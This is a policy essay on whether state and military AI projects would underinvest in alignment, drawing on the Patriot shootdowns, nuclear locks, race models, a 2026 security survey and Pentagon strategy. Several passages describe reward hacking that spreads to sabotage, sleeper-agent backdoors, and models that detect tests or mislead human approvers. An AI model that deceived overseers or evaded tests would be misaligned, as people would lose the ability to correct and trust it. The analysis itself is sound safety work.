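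Even a government with a large budget cannot quickly hire the experts it needs, because most of them work for companies. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, and vetting can take months, so a project that moved into secret facilities would start with only some of the world's alignment researchers. CNAS suggests clearing experts in advance and keeping them on call through the government's existing contracts with AI developers. China could have a similar problem. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing. A project with too few specialists may unintentionally skimp on alignment, because nobody on its staff can tell which tests it has left out.

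Clearances and guarded buildings improve safety by making a model harder to steal. A developer whose model is stolen can't control how carefully the thief runs it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

### Secrecy, liability and blame

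The same secrecy shuts out reviewers. Outside researchers can test a commercial model once it is on sale, and competitors have a reason to look for its faults. Neither group can examine a classified model, and an employee who takes concerns about it to a newspaper risks prosecution. Even official investigators may be able to tell the public very little. When the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot missile system, it published three pages of findings and kept the full report classified.

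The US government also has less to fear from lawsuits than a company does. People can sue it for negligence, but not over policy judgements or wartime combat. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the court gave contractors some protection too. A contractor generally isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. Contractors therefore have a reason to disclose the dangers they know of, but little reason to look for more.

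A state that investigates its own accidents may misidentify the cause. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software procurement and development contribute to military accidents, recounts that the Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. If investigators blamed an operator for an accident that a misaligned model had caused, the model would stay in service.

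Career incentives may also make a military project less careful. Military officers often change posts every two to four years. An officer who fields a system on time can show that to a promotion board, while one who spends those years looking for hidden faults may have only a delay to show. If a fault surfaces later, a successor will have to deal with it. Product managers in companies also move on, but many own shares that a disaster would make worthless. This is a prediction from incentives, and it could be wrong for a service that promotes its best testers.

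War makes people accept more risk, sometimes rightly. If soldiers are dying because they lack a system, an extra month of testing means more deaths, a tradeoff that a software company rarely faces. But a tolerance for risk that made sense in one emergency can carry over into a setting where it doesn't, as it did with the Patriot missile system.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot missile battery has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode's firing rules to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant for the first minutes of a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was tolerable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where targets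 are much easier to misidentify.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on studies done before the Patriot missile system entered service in 1984. The studies indicated that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. Up to that point, the military's testing tradition had worked. Then in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to approve each shot, and the Army was delighted with it. In 1992 Hawley warned colleagues that relying on the mode would lead to trouble, but by his account the warning had no effect.

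Meanwhile, money went to capability. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported $3 billion in spending since the Gulf War on Patriot's ability to destroy ballistic missiles. It also reported a complaint that telling friend from foe had not been a priority in Patriot's development.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot also shot down a British Tornado jet. Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Soon afterward, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher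 fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements had hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

After the second shooting, the US military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of how crews and automation worked together. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

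The Army needed a safer Patriot because its commanders would not use the one they had. No court or regulator had forced it to act. This need for weapons that commanders will use is the best reason to expect more care from armed forces than from companies. A company may profit from a product that occasionally harms strangers, but armed forces have little use for an air defence system that commanders dare not switch on near their own aircraft.

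The case gives much less reason to expect care before an accident. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Hawley gave his warning eleven years before the shootings. After them, an Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the battalion officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. In 2017 he wrote that the Army still did not fully understand the difference between Safeguard's job and Patriot's.

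The missile threat was also small enough for commanders to withdraw the system. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the invasion, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If Iraq had been firing hundreds of missiles at crowded bases, the same commanders might have kept Patriot switched on and accepted the risk to their pilots.

Testing might not have caught the problem either. With that many flights and about 60 Patriot units, the board reckoned there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. Suppose there were two million sightings, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot. The system would shoot down two friendly aircraft on average, but a trial with 10,000 sightings would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. A large test programme could miss a rare misaligned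 action by an AI model in the same way, and the action might appear only after thousands of people had started using the model.

Patriot's failure was obvious because it shot down friendly aircraft. If a misaligned intelligence program slanted its reports, its users might never see such a clear reason to withdraw it.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons present a harder version of the same choice. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre described the "always/never dilemma", in which commanders want a weapon always to work when they have authorised its use and never when they have not. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but it adds another part that can fail when use is authorised.

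In the late 1950s, some American nuclear bombs in Europe were mounted on allied aircraft, with little except an American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. American weapons laboratories developed coded locks, later called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Many officers objected that a lock might jam, or that the codes might not arrive in time during a surprise attack. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks installed on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

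The services that ran the long-range weapons resisted coded controls for longer. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros and left them that way into the 1970s. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable coded control until the 1990s.

It is easy to see why commanders resisted the locks. Suppose a lock has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking an authorised launch and removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an unauthorised one. A commander will see locks fail in exercises but will probably never see the unauthorised launch they prevent. Yet the lock may be well worth having if an unauthorised launch could start a nuclear war. Presidents and weapons designers gave more weight to that danger than did many of the officers whose job was to be ready to launch.

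The services came to accept locks as designers made them more dependable and as the locks turned out to have military uses. An army could station a weapon fitted with a lock near the front or with an ally at less risk of losing control of it. The nuclear equivalent of the alignment tax had fallen, and the locks' military benefits had begun to make up for their drawbacks.

Some AI safety features also reduce readiness, such as requiring human approval or having a model refuse orders it judges improper. Armed forces will probably resist these features at first and accept them as they improve. An engineer can test a nuclear lock by entering a wrong code and checking that the weapon stays safe, but nobody can yet examine a large AI model and confirm that it will pursue the right objective in every situation. Alignment researchers will therefore find it harder to persuade sceptical generals.

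### Why the tax may be higher in military use

Even if developers can teach a model to deceive and use force when properly authorised, it may also do so without authorisation. A model that has learned to mislead an enemy might also mislead an auditor or its own commander.

CNAS cites Anthropic research in which models that learned reward hacking in training also became more inclined to sabotage and deception in unrelated tasks. This wider misbehaviour did not develop when the trainers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, apparently because the training did not teach the model that it was breaking rules. A military trainer might similarly tell a model when deception is authorised, but whether that would work for warfare is an open question.

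Even if it worked, testing it would take a lot of effort. "Never deceive anyone" is a fairly simple rule to test, but testers of a military model would have to check that it deceives when it should and at no other time. If there were four levels of authority, five kinds of recipient and six kinds of operation, testers would have to run many trials for each of 120 combinations.

The problem is worse when a model's behaviour depends on a hidden condition. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in their instructions. The models passed standard safety tests, and the harmful behaviour survived further safety training. A military model would have triggers by design, since an authorised order should change what it does. Testers would need to find out whether anything else triggered the same behaviour.

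War also produces situations missing from the training data. Scharre gave the example of a program meant to warn of a surprise attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no real surprise nuclear attacks on which to train or test a warning system. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a system that gathered signs that the United States might be preparing to strike, such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent, so they sent worthless reports. An AI system trained on such reports would learn what KGB officers thought would please their superiors in Moscow.

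Enemies will try to put military AI in unfamiliar situations. CNAS also suggests that the many stories about military AI turning on its makers may have taught models to expect to play that role. There is evidence that examples of misaligned AI in training data make models more misaligned, but researchers have done little work on whether a military setting has the same effect. It is therefore unknown how much the alignment tax rises in military use.

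If aligning a military system takes a larger share of the budget than aligning a commercial one, a military project that spent the same share as a company would end up with a less aligned system. In a close race, it could also achieve less safety before falling behind.

### Would a single national project spend more on alignment?

Some people want the United States to merge its frontier AI development into one project under government control. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. The Cairo Review judged that by mid-2026 the government was nowhere near taking over the companies, though it was gaining more say over their models.

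Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AI companies are still start-ups with ordinary commercial incentives, and that competition could push all of them to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems begin to improve themselves. He thinks it might be wise to use some of America's lead over China to solve alignment, but that a domestic rival would overtake any company that slowed down alone. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for events that changed every week, whereas a single project could pause to think.

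The race model gives this argument some support. In the model, a leader's care depends on its lead over its nearest rival. The American companies are so close that they keep overtaking one another, while a national project's nearest rival would be in China and probably further behind. The table applies the model's formula to made-up figures, with the leader's safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

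| Who leads the race | Lead over nearest rival | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several American companies | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| A national project, with enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| A national project, with higher enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A national project, after China also merges its laboratories | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, merging the companies quadruples the leader's safety. But a government may mind losing to China far more than one American company minds losing to another. If this enmity grows by as much as the lead does, the safety gain disappears. And if China also responds with its own merger, the project may end up less careful than the companies were.

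Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. The research group expects a merger to reduce racing at home, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could achieve some of the same reduction and teams inside one project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy and lost innovation could shorten it, and China might speed up. A government that had created the project to beat China could also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought leans against a merger, but mainly because of the power it would give whoever controlled the project, not because of its effect on alignment spending.

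A merger would also end what Forethought calls races to the top. Competing companies publish safety research to look responsible, examine each other's systems, and try to build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A monopoly has less reason to do any of this. But these benefits depend on customers being able to judge alignment, and CNAS thinks outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer's alignment work is adequate. Competition would reward companies for appearing safe where misalignment is hidden.

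Advocates of a merger can reply that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. If each of five independent projects has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single project could be four times as risky as each of the five, at 40 percent, and the overall risk would still be slightly lower. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, grants that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

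If the projects' failures are linked, for example because all five use the same flawed training method, the calculation greatly overstates how much risk a merger would remove. Separate projects can also check each other. CNAS advises national security agencies to buy from at least two developers, partly because one developer's model can help find faults in another's if it is about as capable and comes from an independent source. A single project would have to preserve that variety deliberately. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of alignment research its own team.

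The safety of a government or military project would depend on time as well as money. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that each company devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent. The common limit on research lowers the risk far more, even with no increase in that share. The model assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes it only about 1.6 times as fast, while the common limit gives researchers almost four times as long. A national project with a generous alignment budget and an urgent deadline could therefore be more dangerous than one with a modest budget and more time.

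Whether the project took that time would depend on who could stop it. Aschenbrenner imagines its leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months. Their alignment test results are ambiguous, and they have intelligence that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident a government would handle this well. An official who had promised the president a victory over China would find it very hard to delay.

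Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise, but warns that an incautious one could damage national security more than leaving development to companies. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse new training runs, that a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and that staff be able to challenge decisions anonymously through a representative. She also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

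The United States could also share control with its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a joint project led by the United States would have a clearer lead over its adversaries and so less reason to hurry. The partners would have to agree on more decisions, which might slow the project down, but they could use some of the extra time to work on alignment.

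A national project would therefore be freer than a company to spend money and time on alignment, but its leaders might be less inclined to do so. Racing was part of the stated purpose of the programme that the commission recommended in 2024. A board with the power to refuse a training run would matter most in a project like that, but the officials who wanted the race would have the strongest reason not to create one.

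## Does fear of losing control make states more careful?

A government that starts an AI project to win a race still wants to control whatever the project builds. Some people therefore expect states to be careful about alignment out of self-interest, even if no regulator or treaty requires it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Rulers and commanders depend on obedience, because an order achieves nothing if the person who receives it does something else.
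2. A misaligned system will disobey them whenever its objective conflicts with theirs.
3. Rulers and commanders therefore have a selfish reason to pay for alignment.

The argument applies even to governments that don't care about foreigners or future generations, because a general whose own system disobeys him is among the first to suffer.

### Why rulers might want alignment

*You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compares a misaligned AI system to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If a state ordered such a system to hack an enemy's servers, the system might hack the state's own servers instead, because that was an easier way to seize control of its reward. The center concludes that it would not matter if China built misaligned transformative AI first, since the AI would make China weaker.

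This argument is persuasive if the system turns on its owners immediately. But an air force will use a missile that fails one time in twenty if it has nothing better, and a misaligned system might be useful for years before it did anything harmful. A commander's self-interest is a reason to pay for enough alignment to make the system useful, which may be much less than is needed to make it safe. Some of the center's examples, such as an AI that confuses North Korea with Italy, are also reliability faults, which an army would notice quickly.

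Autocrats may have a special reason to fear a disloyal system, because a ruler who loses control of the security services may be killed, while an elected leader may lose office. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. They are writing about the United States, but the danger is at least as great for a ruler who stays in power only because armed men obey him.

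However, an autocrat has to worry that an AI system might obey nobody, or that it might obey the general or engineer who operates it. Alignment helps with the first problem but can make the second worse, since a perfectly obedient system is an ideal tool for a coup. Autocrats have often dealt with disloyal armies by dividing them and putting relatives in charge. If they treat AI the same way, they may keep each system weak and choose supervisors who are loyal but know little about AI. Those supervisors may also be afraid to report that a system is misbehaving.

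Obedience can conflict with safety in a democracy too. Katzke and Futerman point out that people may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and think a superintelligent system would similarly need principles that override its operators' instructions. A commander who fears disobedience may pay to remove such refusals from an AI system.

### What American security specialists fear

The obedience argument works only if officials fear losing control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security specialists conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the 350 people invited, 111 responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had served in the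 Pentagon.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 87% said 10% or more; the median was 33% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said 10% or more |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
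| How should the country balance speed and safety? | 38% chose a balance; 32% favoured safety; 29% favoured speed |

These figures can't be generalized to American officials as a whole. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample probably contains too many people who already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the proposed ban on superintelligence, funded the survey and partnered on it. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt pressure to sound responsible. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey doesn't show what Chinese officials fear.

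The respondents also disagreed widely about the likelihood of AI operating outside human control, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 15 to 75 percent. The same people could think this fairly likely and still give much lower odds of mass death, because AI outside human control need not cause a catastrophe.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that person would accept. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and 61 percent of them put the risk at or above their own limit. That includes nine people whose two answers fell in the same range. Someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent could be among them, because the survey grouped answers between 1 and 5 percent. The other 25 people, or 45 percent of the 56, chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit,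 so they clearly thought the risk was too high.

Twelve percent of respondents set the highest risk they would accept at 20 percent or more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should manage superintelligence, contrasts such attitudes with those of the Manhattan Project. Its scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Twenty percent is more than 60,000 times Compton's limit, though the two aren't directly comparable because he was considering the end of all life. His colleagues could also calculate their risk from known physics, whereas nobody yet has a comparable way to calculate the risk of losing control of AI.

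Fear of losing control did not produce an equally strong demand for caution. Although 87 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control, only 32 percent favoured safety over speed, including 12 percent who strongly favoured it. The survey had no question about how much money or time they would give up for alignment, which would have been a better test of the obedience argument.

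Respondents had little confidence that institutions would act on the danger. In written comments, many said that the government could not test AI systems without relying on the companies that sold them, and that it had no procedure for deciding how to respond to warning signs. One expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. Among the 42 people who answered the questions on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits. Almost half thought their ability to do so would depend entirely on how the system had been built.

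In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that security specialists have largely reached the right conclusion, but that this has not been enough to make their institutions act. Officials can fear losing control and still work for an agency that rewards speed.

### Precautions other than alignment

A frightened government can also take precautions that do nothing to align its systems, such as requiring human approval. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents said only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent wanted a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorisation.

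Human approval is a good safeguard for a nuclear launch because the decision is rare and distinct. But a misaligned system could still mislead the person deciding. Of those who answered the survey's nuclear questions, 62 percent ranked automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, among the three greatest risks when time is short.

Approval is a weaker safeguard when decisions come quickly. Suppose an officer has to approve 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each. If the system gives false reasons for six of them, the officer has little chance of finding them. Some dangerous actions also have no obvious moment for approval. A model that helps train its successor might influence the successor's objectives through thousands of small choices that each look harmless.

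A government can also use weaker or more specialised systems. In one survey, 10 percent of respondents wanted to prioritise AI that was both general-purpose and highly autonomous, while 78 percent preferred systems that were narrower, less autonomous or both. Limiting systems in this way can be a sensible precaution, and the lost performance is part of the alignment tax. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such limits could weaken over time. Each new task that an army hands to AI saves time or money and looks reasonable on its own, but eventually the army can't take the tasks back without being outmatched.

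Fear may also lead to secrecy. If a defence ministry discovers that its model sometimes deceives its operators, it has a reason to classify the discovery, since an enemy could exploit the fault, and it may also want to avoid embarrassment. If it did classify the discovery, outside researchers who might know how to fix the fault would never hear of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to increase secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder.

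### Hidden misalignment

Officials will pay to fix a fault only if they suspect it exists. A misaligned model that behaves well in tests may reassure them when they should be more afraid.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is misaligned, and will use the model only if tests bring that below 5 percent. It believes its tests catch 90 percent of misaligned models, and an aligned model always passes. If the model passes, the ministry calculates that the chance of misalignment is now

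(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

It puts the model into service. But if misaligned models can often tell when they are being tested, and the tests really catch only 20 percent of them, the correct figure is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 16.7%.

The ministry followed its own rule yet accepted more than three times the risk it intended. Its fear of misalignment was genuine, but it trusted its tests too much. The same fear could have led it to pay for better tests if it had known how poor its existing ones were.

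Among survey respondents, 39 percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level ability in every field, and 39 percent were sceptical. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that apparent success in aligning one generation of AI could make governments complacent about the next, just as states have come to treat nuclear deterrence as permanently reliable because it has not yet failed.

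### Fear of the rival

A government that understands the danger of losing control of AI may still fear its enemies more. When survey respondents chose the three greatest AI threats to American security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a risk of losing control of 10 percent or more if the alternative were falling behind.

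Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10 percent chance that they will lose control of it. If they do not build it, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, because either could end their state. By their estimates, building superintelligence therefore halves their risk of the worst outcome, from 20 to 10 percent, even though it endangers everyone else.

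The result depends heavily on how bad the officials think a Chinese victory would be. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and let w be the harm of a controlled Chinese victory as a fraction of the harm of losing control. The expected harm of not building is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9w), compared with 0.1 for building, so the officials should hold back if w is below about 0.44. The example also assumes that building superintelligence removes the danger from China. If an American project made China hurry, the case for building would be weaker.

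The same officials might still delay to work on alignment if they had a comfortable lead. Suppose six more months would cut their own risk of losing control from 10 to 5 percent but give China an 8 percent chance of finishing first. If they again treat a Chinese victory as equal to ruin, waiting raises their total risk from 10 percent to 0.08 + (0.92 × 0.05), or 12.6 percent, so they will not wait. If China's chance of finishing first were only 4 percent, waiting would lower the total to 8.8 percent, and they would take the six months, even though they fear losing control just as much in both cases.

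In the race model, fear of disaster can cancel out rivalry when both states consider disaster much worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite warnings from AI researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. However, this evidence is about researchers and the public. The people who would decide whether to pause may worry more about a rival.

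### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that doesn't fear its own AI might still fear what its rivals would do to stop it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base their strategy on this idea. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it.

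Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals are in danger if it loses control of the AI, but also if it keeps control, because it may then be able to dominate them. They therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. If every state knows this, none will start such a project, because each expects the others to wreck it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the steps a rival could take, from the mildest to the most severe:

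- spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- secretly spoiling training runs or making chips fail;
- openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
- bombing those data centres or power plants;
- attacking or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

They think sabotage is much easier than defence. Training runs are unpredictable, so engineers might mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. Hypersonic missiles could destroy any data centre above ground. Putting a large one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

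They mainly want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They believe a full-speed recursion would probably end in a loss of control with existing safeguards. States tempted to start one would have to consider their rivals' fear as well as their own.

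Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states reduce the risk of accidental war by making clear how they would respond to particular actions and by building data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. A standoff between states could delay superintelligence and leave more time for safety research.

It is doubtful whether states would carry out the threat. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that might look harmless. The paper accepts that a state might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. However, in one of Hendrycks and colleagues'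 own precedents, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Timing makes the threat harder to carry out. Suppose a state thinks bombing a rival's data centres carries a 3 percent risk of nuclear war, and it considers nuclear war as bad as losing to superintelligence. It won't attack while it believes the rival's project has only a 1 percent chance of ruining it. By the time it raises that estimate to 10 percent, the rival may have finished the project or copied its model to many other places.

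Deterrence may also do little to discourage skimping. A state has almost as much reason to fear a superintelligence that faithfully serves its rival as one that is misaligned. Spending an extra year on alignment would also give saboteurs an extra year to attack, so the threat of sabotage could encourage speed and secrecy. It would encourage care only if rivals could verify that a project was well aligned and agreed to leave such projects alone. Current science offers no way to verify this, and rivals would have to trust the state that owned the system before they agreed to leave it alone.

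Sabotage could even cause misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could poison training data or corrupt a model's weights to make the model perform badly. But a damaged model might remain capable and pursue the wrong objective, and its developers might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary training fault.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion about cooperation. People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a state in the race faces three dangers.

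The first is war, because a rival that expects to be at another state's mercy has a strong reason to attack before that state finishes its project. Rivals might not attack if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. The racing state could try to hide the project, but large data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

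The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. The system would give that state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control must be more likely in the kind of world where racing seems worthwhile, though they do not estimate how likely.

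The third danger is a coup by the few people who control the system, which would destroy the democracy that an American project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
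| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think monitoring would not have to be perfect. A state would need only modest confidence that its rival will hold back, and satellites that could spot large new data centres might provide much of it.

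The payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race even though both would be better off if neither did. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that even an unopposed victory would be dangerous. Leaders who are confident they can control their own AI will not believe this.

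Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause. They expect states to break a treaty that has no verification or threat of force behind it, and they note that armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. Katzke and Futerman answer this kind of objection by arguing that the danger of war may be enough to enforce an agreement. Both proposals therefore rely partly on the fear of attack, and both need a way to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

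Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. That has become harder, because in 2026 the companies that train the most advanced commercial models also supply the Pentagon. Inspectors who found a huge training run could not easily tell whether it was for a consumer product, a military system or an attempt at superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

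Their proposed treaty would also leave out most military AI. They consider an agreement on all AI development infeasible because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart, and they suggest separate agreements for systems such as autonomous drones and cyberweapons. A defence ministry could therefore comply with a ban on superintelligence and still cut alignment work on the systems it already uses.

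## What do American military rules say about speed and alignment?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy, which the Department of War (2026) released that month, treats military AI as a race. In it he tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". In June President Trump ordered the department to make its AI steerable and controllable, and Congress had already told it to write testing standards. These rules don't strictly contradict one another, because a department can hurry and still test. When time is short, officials will probably follow the rules that have deadlines, staff and money behind them.

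### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to have AI companies' latest models ready for military use within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot deliver that quickly is less likely to win contracts. He set aside none of the 30 days for testing. If a proper check of a new model took 90 days, staff would use it for two months before the testers finished. The Pentagon could avoid this by testing models before their release, but the strategy contains no order to seek early access.

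Hegseth also chose seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the steps that end in a strike. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy systems and how long their operating cycles take. Every command and agency had to pick at least three follow-on projects, and the AI office ranks them by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

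These measures would expose a system that plainly does not work, because people would stop using it, but not a misaligned system that seemed to work well. An officer who spent a month looking for hidden misalignment would drop in the speed rankings.

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approvals. Hegseth told Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The board cannot waive the realistic tests that federal law requires for major weapons before full production, but it can waive many of the rules for testing software and AI models, because those are the Pentagon's own.

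Michael also oversees the AI office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary until a 2025 reorganisation. Some analysts warned that the change would bury the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office move much more quickly. The arrangement also puts Michael in charge of both delivering AI fast and deciding which tests to waive.

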